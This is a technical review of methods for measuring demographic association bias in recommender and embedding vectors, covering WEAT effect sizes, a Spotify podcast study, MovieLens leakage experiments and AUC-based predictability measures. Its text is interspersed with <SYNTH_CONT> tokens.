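The effect size cannot exceed 2, and it reaches 2 whenever all the items within each set have the same score, however small $\Delta$ is. If songs A and B scored 0.001 and songs C and D scored −0.001, the effect size would be 2. If A and B instead scored 1 and 0, and C and D scored 0 and −1, $\Delta$ would be 500 times as large but the effect size would be only 1.41. An auditor should therefore report $\Delta$ as well.

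The ceiling also compresses large effect sizes. Dividing $\Delta$ by the spread within the sets, $\sigma$, gives a measure with no upper limit. On that scale, the effect size of 1.50 that Caliskan and colleagues found for flowers and insects becomes 2.3, and the 1.81 they found for names and careers becomes 4.3. The ceiling rises when the sets are unequal in size, reaching 3.33 when one set has 90% of the items, so effect sizes aren't comparable if the items are split between the sets in different proportions.

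The differential score and the effect size don't show which group a set is closer to. If one genre averages 0.5 and another 0.3, both are closer to women, but the differential score is positive, as it would also be if the second genre were closer to men. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, call a difference between sets "stereotype" and an average lean across all of them "skew". An auditor has to look at the average association scores to detect skew.

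### Objections to the tests

Ethayarajh and colleagues showed how easily the choice of words can determine WEAT's result. "Door" is more male than "curtain" when the attribute words are "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they are "man" and "woman". WEAT gives an effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0 in both cases. The effect size is always 2 in one direction or the other when each set contains a single word.

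The p-values are so low because two words can be split in only two ways, and the strict inequality excludes the real split. Counting it would raise both p-values to 0.5, so neither result would be significant. The reversal is harder to dismiss. Caliskan and colleagues defend their word lists by saying that they took them from existing psychological studies instead of inventing them, and that longer lists reduce the influence of any one word's other meanings.

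A recommender audit leaves less room for this kind of manipulation, because the attribute sets can be large random samples of women and men. But the auditor still chooses the items. Picking the two genres with the most lopsided audiences will produce a large effect size that may not represent the catalogue. The choice can also hide associations. In the permutation table, comparing songs A and C with songs B and D gives a differential score of 0, although all four songs are strongly associated with a gender. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes the general point that WEAT can confirm a stereotype but cannot prove that there is none.

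Another objection is that vector length can distort the score. The length of a word's vector depends on how common the word is, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that WEAT can give a neutral word a non-zero score if the two attribute words differ in frequency. A recommender can have the same problem. Suppose a song's vector is (1, 0), a woman's is (1, 0) and a man's is (1, 1). The model predicts that each person will play the song once, but the song's cosine similarity is 1 with the woman and 0.71 with the man, so its association score is 0.29.

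Schröder and colleagues reply that cosine is the relevant measure where a system uses it directly, for instance to cluster documents, and that it gives every word in a set equal weight. The better measure therefore depends on how the recommender scores items. The cosine-based association score suits a recommender that retrieves items by cosine. For one that ranks by dot product, it is better to use the item's dot product with the difference between the groups' average vectors, because this equals the difference between the groups' average predicted scores.

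Schröder and colleagues agree that WEAT is flawed. They found that it can overestimate or underestimate bias and its results aren't comparable between embedding models. But they defend measuring the vectors directly, because a test on a task that uses the vectors mixes their bias with any bias the task introduces.

### Significance, and the audits of job-matching models

A p-value in a psychology study reflects variation among the people tested, but in WEAT the "subjects" are words, as Caliskan and colleagues point out. Their draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), likens a word embedding to an average over everyone who wrote the text, with no way to observe how those people differ. The permutation test also treats every vector as exact, even though an association based on a handful of co-occurrences is more likely to be spurious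 than one based on thousands. Ethayarajh and colleagues attach no significance test to RIPA for this reason. The same problem arises for a podcast with ten listeners. Retraining the recommender on different samples of users would show how much the podcast's score varies.

*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) uses the p-value only as a relative measure, not to judge statistical significance. Values closer to 0.5 indicate a weaker stereotype.

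With enough data, even a trivial difference can also be statistically significant. Yadav (2026), a researcher at the staffing company Randstad, encountered this problem in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, an audit of text-embedding models of the kind that match CVs to job advertisements. Such models learn from text instead of users' behaviour, but auditors can measure their vectors in the same way. Yadav calculated the average cosine between men's and women's biographies within each of 28 professions, using 99,000 public biographies in total. A lower average was meant to indicate more gender bias.

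The initial analysis compared models by pooling every pair of biographies, up to 290 million in a single profession. A difference of 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero. But each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Yadav corrected this by treating each profession as one observation, leaving 28 observations. To estimate uncertainty within a profession, Yadav resampled individual biographies, using the fact that the average cosine between two groups equals the dot product of their average unit vectors.

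After the correction, knowledge distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, still had a large effect. It lowered the average cosine from 0.776 to 0.599, with a decrease in all 28 professions. Training the same model to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of documents lowered the average by only 0.012, which wasn't significant.

This doesn't show that distillation increased gender bias, because anything that spreads all the biographies further apart also lowers the score. Suppose the unit vectors for men's and women's biographies have the same average, so that there is no average gender difference. The score is 0.81 if that average has length 0.9, and 0.36 if it has length 0.6. To rule out this explanation, an auditor has to compare the similarity between genders with the similarity within each gender. Yadav found that the result was unstable, and sometimes reversed,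 when the vectors were re-centred or their main components were removed.

Yadav therefore relies partly on another benchmark, which compares a model's similarity scores for stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. Both distilled models favoured stereotypes about professions, by 0.013 and 0.007 in cosine similarity. These results come from 24 tests that were not corrected for multiple comparisons, and the results for race, gender and religion were mixed, so the evidence against distillation is at most suggestive.

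Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) applied WEAT itself in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*. They compared 20 job postings that used words like "competitive" with 20 that used words like "supportive", measuring how similar the postings were to Caliskan and colleagues' lists of eight male and eight female words. In two embedding models, the competitive postings were more strongly associated with the male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. Three of the four p-values were 0.0005, about the lowest that their 2,000 random splits could produce.

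The postings were synthetic, and the researchers had chosen the vocabulary to fit the two themes, so the result is better evidence about that vocabulary than about real job advertisements. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also conclude that the supportive postings must be closer to the female words than to the male ones. The effect size can't show this, because both sets of postings could be closer to the male words and still differ. The association scores also didn't match the ratings that separate chat models gave to candidates. In one embedding model, job titles had a larger effect size than full descriptions, but titles shown alone had no significant effect on the ratings.

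### More than two groups

Seven age brackets form 21 pairs, and Beattie and colleagues warn that the number of comparisons soon becomes overwhelming. But all 21 differences for an item come from seven average cosines, so an auditor can report those seven numbers and the gap between the highest and the lowest.

Language researchers have also tried to combine several groups into a single score. Schröder and colleagues describe one called mean average cosine similarity (MAC). For a set of items $T$ and $K$ groups of users $A_1, \dots, A_K$, it is

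$$\mathrm{MAC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,K}\sum_{q \in T}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bigl(1 - \text{average cosine of } q \text{ with } A_j\bigr)$$

This averages the distances to all the groups without comparing them. Song A has distances of 0 from the women and 2/3 from the men, which average 1/3. A song with a distance of 1/3 from both groups would get the same result, despite having no association with either. A generalised WEAT also handles more than two groups, but Schröder and colleagues find that it shares the original's flaws.

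Age is continuous, so grouping it into brackets discards some information. Caliskan and colleagues developed a second test for continuous properties, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, which uses regression to check whether association scores predict a known number. Across 50 occupations, an occupation's association with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women. A recommender audit could similarly test whether podcasts' association scores predict the average age of their listeners.

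It is also possible to build age into the score itself. If $t_u$ is a user's age and $\bar t$ the average age, the slope of a regression of the item's cosines on age is

$$\frac{\sum_u (t_u - \bar t)\cos(q,u)}{\sum_u (t_u - \bar t)^2} = \hat q \cdot \frac{\sum_u (t_u - \bar t)\,\hat u}{\sum_u (t_u - \bar t)^2}$$

This is again the dot product of the item's unit vector and a single direction. Replacing age with 1 for women and 0 for men gives the ordinary association score. A single direction can't show that a song appeals most to people in the middle of the age range. For example, if a song's cosines are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 with users aged 20, 40 and 60, the slope is zero. Scores by age bracket would reveal the peak, which is a reason to report them alongside the slope.

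### Scoring one user at a time

All of these scores average over users, so very different groups can have the same average. If two of ten women have a cosine similarity of 1 with a song and the other eight have 0.25, the average is 0.4, the same as if all ten had 0.4. In the first case, two women account for half of the total.

Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, reverse the WEAT approach and score each user separately. Their users are authors of social media posts. They add a unique token to the start of each author's posts and continue training a language model, so that the token's vector comes to summarise how the author writes. The score compares this vector $u$ with two lists of words or phrases, $A$ and $B$, such as terms for gun safety and gun rights:

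$$s(u) = \frac{\text{average of } \cos(u,a) \text{ over } A \;-\; \text{average of } \cos(u,b) \text{ over } B}{\text{standard deviation of all these cosines}}$$

Bento and colleagues test a score by shuffling the words between the two lists 2,000 times and counting how many shuffles give a score at least as large as the real one in either direction. The p-value is this count plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one, so it can never be zero. Testing thousands of users at the 5% level would flag many by chance, so they use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged users to 5%.

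The scores clearly separated automated from human Twitter accounts in a set of 1,140 of each, although the scoring had no access to the labels. On a white-supremacist forum, users' vectors were strongly associated with lists of slurs, and their scores drifted to the political right as they kept posting.

The same calculation would work in a recommender with two sets of items in place of the word lists. An auditor could then count how many women are closer to sports podcasts than to true crime, which can't be determined from an average. The sets would need to be reasonably large, because with three items in each, the two-sided p-value can't fall below about 0.1. Like WEAT's effect size, the score can also be large when the difference in cosines is tiny. A user with cosines of 0.101 with every item in one set and 0.099 with every item in the other would get the maximum score of 2, so the auditor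 should also report each user's difference in cosines.

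## Gender in a podcast recommender: the main industry study

The main evidence on attribute association bias in a commercial system comes from Beattie and colleagues, who applied their scores to Spotify's podcast recommender. They trained the model twice, once with users' gender as an input and once without. If the association came only from that input, it should have disappeared from the second version.

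### The model and the test genres

The model is a neural network that imitates matrix factorisation and generates the candidates for later ranking. It learns from features of each user, the identity of each podcast, and whether the user responded to the podcast positively or negatively. Training weights some examples more heavily to offset popularity bias. The whole study ran offline, so it did not change any listener's recommendations.

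The researchers sampled 9,500 women and 9,500 men registered in the United States, along with 31,181 English-language podcasts. Keeping to one country and one language reduced the risk of mistaking a cultural difference for a gender difference.

The researchers chose true crime and sports podcasts for the test sets. Earlier audience research had found that true crime listeners are mostly women and sports listeners mostly men, and Spotify's own listening data confirmed both patterns. The genre labels came partly from the hosts and partly from Spotify's cataloguing, and the researchers left podcasts with both labels out of the comparison. They could instead have tested for an association with the host's gender, since one industry survey had found men more likely to listen to podcasts hosted by men.

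This choice makes the study a good check on the method, because a score that did not differ between these two genres would be of little use. It also means the results are probably near the extreme for the catalogue.

### Predicting gender from user vectors

The researchers trained three linear classifiers to predict gender from the user vectors. They trained one on a random sample of users and the other two only on the users furthest towards either end of the difference-of-averages direction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

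| Users in the training set | Test accuracy, gender as input | Test accuracy, gender removed |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 women and 6,000 men at random | 99.3% | 82.9% |
| 2,500 women and 2,500 men at the extremes | 96.4% | 81.5% |
| 200 women and 200 men at the extremes | 96.0% | 73.6% |

The paper's text gives 82.2% for the first classifier without gender, where its table gives 82.9%. The difference is too small to matter.

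The 99.3% is unsurprising, since the model received each user's gender and the user vector retained it. The second column, where the model did not receive gender, is more informative. A classifier could still tell women from men about five times out of six, using only what the model had learned from listening and the other user features.

Beattie and colleagues also note that when gender was an input, classifiers trained on the extreme users perfectly separated the users they were trained on. They take this as evidence that more stereotypical users are easier to separate, but the researchers had chosen these users because they lay far apart.

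Their plots of the vectors are slightly better evidence. They selected the 200 women and 200 men at the extremes in the version with gender, then plotted the same people's vectors from the version without it. The main axis of variation among them still had a cosine of 0.91 with the gender direction, compared with 0.89 in the version with gender. The podcasts separated less clearly along this axis than they had with gender as an input.

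### The association scores

Positive scores here mean closer to women, and the differential score is the true crime total minus the sports total.

| | Gender as input | Gender removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score, true crime | 90.93 | 73.98 | −18.6% |
| Group score, sports | −521.34 | −406.59 | −22.0% |
| Differential score | 612.27 | 480.59 | −21.5% |
| Effect size | 1.81 | 1.78 | −1.7% |

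The differential score was significant in permutation tests for both versions. Beattie and colleagues conclude that removing gender reduced the association, but that a significant amount remained. They also conclude that sports podcasts are much more strongly associated with gender than true crime podcasts are, and account for most of the differential score.

The first conclusion holds up. The second depends heavily on the number of podcasts in each genre, because the group score is a sum.

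### How much more gendered is sports?

The paper doesn't give the sizes of the two genres, but their ratio can be worked out from its other results. The calculations here and under the next heading are based on the published tables and don't appear in the paper.

The researchers used their gender classifiers to label the podcasts in both genres, treating "female" as the correct label for true crime and "male" as the correct label for sports. They report recall, the share of a genre that got its expected label, and precision, the share of podcasts with a given label that belonged to the expected genre. The classifier trained on random users labelled 87% of true crime podcasts female. It also labelled 9% of sports podcasts female. Of all the podcasts it labelled female, 74% were true crime. If there are $T$ true crime podcasts and $S$ sports podcasts, then

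$$\frac{0.87\,T}{0.87\,T + 0.09\,S} = 0.74 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{S}{T} \approx 3.4$$

The published tables allow twelve such estimates, one for each combination of three classifiers, two versions of the model and two genres. Eleven are between 3.2 and 3.5, and the other is 3.9. This is about as much variation as one would expect from figures rounded to two decimal places.

The sports group score is 5.7 times as large as the true crime score, but sports has 3.4 times as many podcasts, so the average sports podcast is only about 1.7 times as strongly associated with a gender as the average true crime podcast. The direction score, which is an average, is −0.234 for sports and 0.138 for true crime along the difference-of-averages direction, which is also a ratio of 1.7 in magnitude. The two scores are nearly the same calculation for this direction, so their agreement mainly confirms the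 estimate of the genres' sizes.

Even the 1.7 figure depends on treating zero as neutral. The paper doesn't report the average score of all 31,181 podcasts. If that average were −0.05, the two genres would be almost equally gendered relative to the rest of the catalogue.

### Why the score fell and the effect size didn't

Removing gender cut the differential score, the gap between the genres' averages, by about 21%. The effect size barely changed because it divides that gap by the standard deviation, which also fell, by about 19%. The genres still overlapped almost as little as before.

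The direction scores help explain the shrinkage. Dividing a genre's group score by its direction score gives roughly the number of podcasts times $\lVert\delta\rVert$, the distance between the average woman and the average man:

| | Gender as input | Gender removed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 521.34 / 0.234 = 2,228 | 406.59 / 0.209 = 1,945 | 0.87 |
| True crime | 90.93 / 0.138 = 659 | 73.98 / 0.129 = 573 | 0.87 |

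The number of podcasts didn't change, so the distance between the average woman and the average man must have fallen by about 13%. The rest of the reduction came from the podcasts, whose cosines with the gender direction fell by 11% for sports and 7% for true crime. More than half of the improvement therefore came from female and male users moving closer together, which is where one would expect removing a user's gender to have the most effect.

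Because the genres are unequal in size, the largest possible effect size is about 2.4 instead of 2. An effect size of 1.81 therefore means that the genres' averages are about 2.8 within-genre standard deviations apart. After gender is removed, they are about 2.7 apart. If the scores within each genre followed bell curves with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between the averages would put 92% of podcasts in the correct genre before gender is removed and 91% after.

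How much the shrinkage matters depends on how the vectors are used. In a system that compares raw cosines, smaller differences can have a smaller effect. But a ranking model that learns its own weights can scale the shrunken signal back up, so for that kind of model the effect size is a better guide to how much signal remains.

### The answer depends on the direction

Beattie and colleagues calculated the direction score using five directions. In each cell below, the number before the arrow is for the model with gender as an input, and the number after it is for the model without gender.

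| Direction | True crime | Sports | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.138 → 0.129 | −0.234 → −0.209 | 1.81 → 1.78 |
| Classifier, random users | 0.132 → 0.182 | −0.142 → −0.141 | 1.69 → 1.77 |
| Classifier, 5,000 extreme users | 0.137 → 0.131 | −0.234 → −0.187 | 1.81 → 1.76 |
| Classifier, 400 extreme users | 0.118 → 0.115 | −0.239 → −0.062 | 1.79 → 1.34 |
| First component of random pairs | 0.012 → 0.054 | −0.061 → −0.151 | 0.49 → 1.43 |

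With the classifier trained on random users, removing gender as an input seems to have strengthened true crime's association with women. The researchers suggest that group averages may miss something subtle about individual female listeners. A simpler possibility is that the classifier's direction changed. When gender is an input, every user vector reliably encodes it, and the classifier will rely on that encoding. Podcasts have no gender input and may vary little along this direction, so their cosines with it would be low. Without the input, the classifier has to rely on differences in taste, which podcast vectors also reflect, so the cosines would rise even if the podcast vectors hadn't moved. Consistent with this, the cosine between the classifier's direction and the difference of averages was 0.79 with gender as an input and 0.89 without it.

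The classifier trained on 400 extreme users suggests the opposite, that the association of sports with men nearly vanished. This classifier is the least trustworthy of the three, with 73.6% accuracy on new users and a cosine of only 0.38 with the difference of averages after gender was removed. Its genre labels also changed the most. The precision of its "female" label for true crime fell from 0.80 to 0.49. For every 100 true crime podcasts, there are about 340 sports podcasts. The number of these sports podcasts it labelled female rose from about 20 to 88, while the number of true crime podcasts it labelled female hardly changed. The other two classifiers showed no significant change in their genre labels.

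The random-pair direction failed one of the three validity checks, and Beattie and colleagues advise against using it. When the model doesn't use gender as an input, this direction is almost perpendicular to the difference of averages, with a cosine of 0.06, yet it separates sports from true crime podcasts with an effect size of 1.43. These genres differ in many ways besides the gender of their listeners, so they will be far apart along many directions in the space. A large effect size between them therefore doesn't show that a direction represents gender.

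### From podcasts back to listeners

The study's broadest test covered podcasts of all genres. The researchers applied the classifiers trained on users directly to podcast vectors and compared the labels with each podcast's actual audience. These are the results for the classifier trained on random users.

| Podcast's audience | Labelled "female", gender as input | Labelled "female", gender removed |
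|---|---|---|
| 80–90% women | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| 70–80% women | 95.2% | 98.3% |
| 60–70% women | 86.5% | 94.9% |
| 50–60% women | 70.8% | 86.7% |
| 50–60% men | 47.6% | 69.7% |
| 60–70% men | 28.5% | 48.4% |
| 70–80% men | 13.2% | 25.3% |
| 80–90% men | 5.1% | 9.7% |

The labels follow the audience closely in both versions, although the classifier's training data included no podcasts. This is better evidence of a general pattern than the comparison of two hand-picked genres.

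Removing gender made the labels more accurate for podcasts with mostly female audiences and less accurate for those with mostly male audiences. Beattie and colleagues suggest that the model may represent "male" and "not male" instead of male and female. A shift in the classifier's cut-off would produce the same pattern. Labels in every row of the table shift towards "female", and the point at which half the podcasts get each label moves from audiences with a slight male majority to audiences that are 60–70% male. The cut-off is based on users, and podcast vectors may be centred elsewhere. Moving the cut-off for podcasts would show whether any information about male audiences was lost.

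The researchers also predicted listeners' gender from podcasts, using a classifier trained on the average vector of the top three podcasts in each user's listening history. It was 83.2% accurate with podcast vectors from the model that had gender as an input, and 82.9% accurate with vectors from the model that didn't. Both figures are close to the accuracy achieved with full user vectors once gender was removed. The input evidently added a great deal of gender information to the user vectors and almost none to the podcast vectors.

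The near-constant overall accuracy hides a change in who was misclassified. The share of women the classifier labelled male fell from 17.9% to 11.3%, while the share of men it labelled female rose from 15.7% to 23.7%.

Other teams at the company can't keep gender out of a model just by dropping users' gender and the user vectors, because podcast vectors combined with a listening history still reveal it. The researchers didn't compare this with a classifier that received only the podcasts' titles. Knowing that someone's favourites are three sports shows may be enough to make a good guess. If so, the information comes from which podcasts people choose, and the vectors are only a convenient way to represent it.

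### What one recommender can't settle

The study shows that removing gender as an input didn't remove the association, at least in this model. It can't show how the association survived, because the model kept its other user features, and some of the association may have come through those rather than through listening.

The size of the reduction is also uncertain. The study compares one model of each kind, and retraining the same network from a different random starting point would change the scores somewhat. Without several runs of each version, it is hard to know how much of the 21.5% fall to attribute to gender. The permutation tests don't capture this variation.

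The results apply to women and men in one country and to a medium with unusually gendered audiences. Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their methods might perform differently where the associations are weaker. Most importantly, they measured only the vectors in the candidate generator and didn't test whether a woman and a man with similar listening histories would receive different final recommendations.

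Spotify's model and data are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the study. The researchers proposed repeating it on public data such as Last.fm, a set of music listening records, but no independent group appears to have published association scores for any public data set. Beattie, who led the podcast study, reports two case studies of gender in a dissertation, but these aren't independent. Public data sets such as MovieLens 1M, which includes users' genders and films' genres, have everything the calculation requires.

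### Removing the attribute from other systems

Other researchers have tested the narrower claim that a trait survives when the system doesn't receive it. In *EXTRACT*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained user and film vectors on the MovieLens 1M ratings alone. A classifier then predicted gender with 73% accuracy, identified younger users with about 72% and older users with 68%, and predicted occupation with 59%. The researchers balanced the groups, so guessing would have scored 50% each time. The gender result is below the podcast model's 82.9%. This fits the idea that podcast listening is more gendered than film ratings, but the models differ too much for a strict comparison.

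Guo and colleagues also tested how gender and age combine. They averaged the user vectors in each of 14 groups defined by the two traits, then tried to rebuild each average by adding one vector for the gender and another for the age bracket. The rebuilt vectors had a cosine of 0.998 with the real ones, but this is weak evidence because randomly shuffled labels still gave 0.965 to 0.990. The match rate is better evidence, since a rebuilt vector matched the correct group 79% of the time, compared with at most 14% after shuffling. When they added occupation, making 241 groups, the match rate fell to 23%. These are group averages, so the result doesn't mean that a person's taste is the sum of their gender and age.

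*Gender In Gender Out* (Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson, 2022) is the closest public parallel to Spotify's comparison. Slokom and colleagues trained a factorisation machine, a relative of matrix factorisation that accepts extra inputs, with and without gender on two MovieLens datasets and one Last.fm dataset. They then tried to predict each user's gender from a list of 50 recommendations. They scored the predictions with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for women and men separately and averages the two results.

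| Data | Always guessing the larger group | Gender removed | Gender as input |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.420 | 0.486 | 0.535 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.419 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| Last.fm | 0.367 | 0.494 | 0.508 |

Slokom and colleagues conclude that the lists contain a weak but consistent signal whether or not gender is an input. But their baseline is too easy to beat. It always guesses the larger group, so it scores zero for the smaller one, which lowers its average. Flipping a coin would score about 0.47 on the MovieLens sets and 0.50 on Last.fm. By that standard, the signal when gender is not an input is slight on MovieLens and absent on Last.fm. The classifier may also have favoured the larger group and missed information in the lists, so the result doesn't rule out a stronger signal.

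The experiment is more useful as evidence of how removing gender affects recommendations. Recommendations became less accurate on the two smaller data sets but slightly more accurate on MovieLens 1M. On all three, the recommender drew on a wider range of items. For MovieLens 1M, it recommended 1,988 different films instead of 1,703.

The same difficulty arises in newer systems that choose feed posts with a language model. *Polarization by Default* (2026) reports that the posts these systems selected differed demographically from the available posts. When the researchers trained a second model to predict which posts would be selected, demographic features contributed almost nothing directly to its predictions. They attribute the skew to indirect discrimination, in which other features stand in for the demographic ones.

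The strongest evidence about outcomes comes from advertising on Facebook. Its Lookalike Audiences tool finds people who resemble those on an advertiser's list. After settling a discrimination lawsuit in 2019, Facebook introduced Special Ad Audiences, a version for housing, credit and job ads that didn't use age, gender, postcode or several other profile fields. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two tools. They uploaded lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, with a known mix of women and men, and ran the same neutral ad for Google Search to the audiences each tool produced.

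When the starting list contained only women, the ordinary tool delivered the ad to an audience that was 96.1% female, and the version without gender reached one that was 91.2% female. When the list contained only men, the audience was over 99% male with the ordinary tool and over 95% male with the version without gender. The results for age were similar. With a list of people aged 18 to 24, both tools reached people whose average age was 21.9.

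Facebook's delivery system, which decides who in an ad's audience sees it, also adds a skew. With the ordinary tool, a list with equal numbers of women and men produced an audience that was about 70% male. A skew towards men can't explain why the all-female list still reached so many women. In another test, Sapiezynski and colleagues targeted different job ads at the same balanced audience. An ad for jobs in artificial intelligence went mostly to young men, and one for supermarket jobs went mostly to middle-aged women.

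Facebook hasn't published how the tool represents people, so this is evidence about removing inputs in general, not about latent factor models in particular. Unlike the podcast study, it measures who ends up seeing what. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* case page, Facebook's parent company agreed in June 2022 to stop using the tool for housing ads. It replaced the tool with a system designed to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees the ads.

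## What the vectors reveal and what reaches the recommendation list

The podcast study found a gender signal in both its association scores and its classifier accuracy. A model can have one signal without the other, and neither shows whether women and men receive different recommendations.

### Association and predictability

Association concerns where the vectors lie, while predictability is how well any classifier can recover an attribute from them. Suppose half the women have the vector (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while half the men have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). The first number could measure a preference for horror films over romances, and the second a preference for war films over musicals. The women all care about horror and romance but disagree about which is better, and the men all care about war films and musicals but disagree about which is better.

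Both groups have an average vector of (0, 0), so every possible item has an association score of zero. Yet gender is perfectly predictable, because anyone whose first number isn't zero is a woman. If the catalogue has one film at each of the four points, each user's top recommendation is the film at their own point. No film is then the top recommendation for both a woman and a man, and an audit that relied on association scores would miss this.

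In a sample as large as the podcast study's, even a gap of 0.04 standard deviations between the group averages is statistically significant. But if the values in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be further towards the "female" end than a randomly chosen man only 51% of the time.

### AUC and balanced accuracy

That percentage is an example of the usual measure of predictability, the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. A classifier gives each user a score for how likely they are to be a woman, and a cut-off turns the scores into labels. Each cut-off labels some share of the women correctly (the true positive rate) and some share of the men incorrectly (the false positive rate). The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every cut-off, and AUC is the area beneath it. If $s_W$ is the score of a random woman and $s_M$ that of a random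 man, this area equals

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_W > s_M) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_W = s_M)$$

For example, if two women score 0.9 and 0.4 and three men score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the woman has the higher score in five of the six woman-man pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier gets 1. An AUC well below 0.5 is also informative, because reversing the ranking turns an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8.

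Balanced accuracy uses a single cut-off. It averages the share of women labelled correctly and the share of men labelled correctly, so each group counts equally whatever its size. Plain accuracy gives more weight to the larger group. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (Roy, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail to compare the three measures. Its four classifiers predict gender from the ratings in MovieLens 1M, where 71.7% of users are men. Averaging each classifier's results for men and women gives its balanced accuracy.

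| Classifier | Accuracy | Men correct | Women correct | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "male" | 71.7% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost | 69.7% | 68.9% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | 77.6% | 84.3% | 60.3% | 72.3% | 0.82 |
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 78.8% | 81.3% | 80.1% | 0.88 |
| Support vector classifier | 80.0% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 80.3% | 0.88 |

AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, correctly identifies about seven in ten users of each gender, yet its accuracy is lower than that of labelling everyone male. XGBoost, which combines decision trees, is only two points less accurate than logistic regression but misses 40% of the women.

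An association score sometimes also predicts an attribute well. Bento and colleagues used one of their association scores, which contrasts the vocabulary of scams and finance with that of daily life, to separate automated Twitter accounts from human ones. The score reached an AUC of 0.961, and adding three more scores didn't improve it.

### What ratings and user vectors give away

In 2018, Resheff and colleagues predicted gender from MovieLens vectors with 77.0% accuracy, which was early evidence of leakage. The vectors clearly contain information about gender, but we can't tell how much from this figure because the paper didn't report results for women and men separately. If the classifier labelled every man correctly, it found only 19% of the women, and its balanced accuracy was 59%. If it instead found every woman, its balanced accuracy was 84%.

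Resheff and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the idea that a model encodes demographics only because this improves its recommendations. When they lengthened the vectors from ten numbers to fifty, accuracy in predicting age bracket rose from 41.3% to 44.9%, but the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top ten recommendations fell from 3.05% to 2.65%. Resheff and colleagues also raised the possibility that a stranger could infer someone's traits by glancing at the recommendations on their screen, and left it to later research to test how much such lists reveal.

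Roy and colleagues worked with ratings that no recommender had processed. They imagined an advertiser, insurer or criminal who has people's ratings and knows the stereotypes about what women and men watch. To establish those stereotypes, they surveyed 630 people about 21 film genres. Men were more likely to favour action, adventure, comedy, crime, horror and war films, and women animation, drama, family films and romance. After adjusting for the other genres, the odds of being male were 5.4 times as high among people who liked action films a lot as among people who didn't like them at all. Nearly three quarters of the respondents were students or teachers, and most were aged 21 to 35, so these preferences may not hold more widely.

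The researchers then counted how many "male" and "female" genres each user's films belonged to, and gave the classifiers these counts along with the ratings. In ten-fold cross-validation, the AUC on MovieLens rose from 0.86 to 0.87. The results varied by about 0.015 between folds, so the gain is hardly distinguishable from noise. On a sparser data set from Yahoo, the AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.83 or 0.84, depending on the classifier.

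Roy and colleagues take this improvement as evidence that the ratings contain gender stereotypes. But the improvement measures only how much the genre counts help beyond the ratings themselves. A classifier trained on which films each person rated can already learn that rating action films suggests the user is a man, so even a highly stereotyped data set might show no gain. Predicting gender from the genre counts alone would be a better test.

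They also report that 74.5% of MovieLens users and 72.5% of Yahoo users have tastes that match the stereotype for their gender. This figure has the same flaw as plain accuracy. If every user had rated more "male" genres than "female" ones, 71.7% of MovieLens users and 71.1% of Yahoo users would have matched, because those are the shares of men. The privacy concern is better supported, since an AUC of 0.86 from ratings alone is high.

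### Comparing vectors with lists

Many researchers have tried to remove demographic information from user vectors. They usually judge success by representation AUC, the AUC of a classifier that predicts a user's group from those vectors alone. They assume that lowering it brings the system closer to recommendation parity, where recommendations don't differ systematically between groups. Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026), in *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, tested this assumption by also measuring recommendation AUC, which shows how well a user's group can be predicted from the recommendation lists.

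Their main model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the items a user has liked into a vector and then tries to reconstruct them. It recommends the items with the highest reconstructed probabilities that the user hasn't already liked. The researchers compared it with versions designed to hide users' gender or age. Some add or remove items in a user's history before compressing it, while another uses adversarial training to filter the vector. All the tests used people who were not in the recommender's training data.

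The researchers predicted each user's group from their top 40 recommendations in two ways. One was a neural network that reads the whole list. The other is much simpler. For each item, they calculated a demographic ratio:

$$\text{ratio}_i = \frac{\text{interactions with item } i \text{ by the smaller group}}{\text{all interactions with item } i}$$

A user's score is the median ratio of the items on their list. For example, if women are the smaller group and a list of five films has ratios of 0.10, 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, the score is 0.35. Ranking all users by this score gives an AUC.

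On MovieLens, recommendation AUC approached 0.5 while representation AUC was still about 0.6, for both gender and age. By these measures, the lists had become nearly neutral, but the vectors still contained some information about the user's gender and age. An AUC of 0.6 is a weak signal, corresponding to a balanced accuracy of about 57% if the classifier's scores follow bell curves with equal spread in both groups.

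Vassøy and colleagues also generated synthetic data with 4,000 users and 4,000 items, controlling how much the groups' tastes overlapped. For the ordinary autoencoder, the AUC from the median ratio rose almost linearly with representation AUC. The unmodified model therefore passed most of the group difference on to its recommendation lists, and representation AUC tracked the difference in those lists well.

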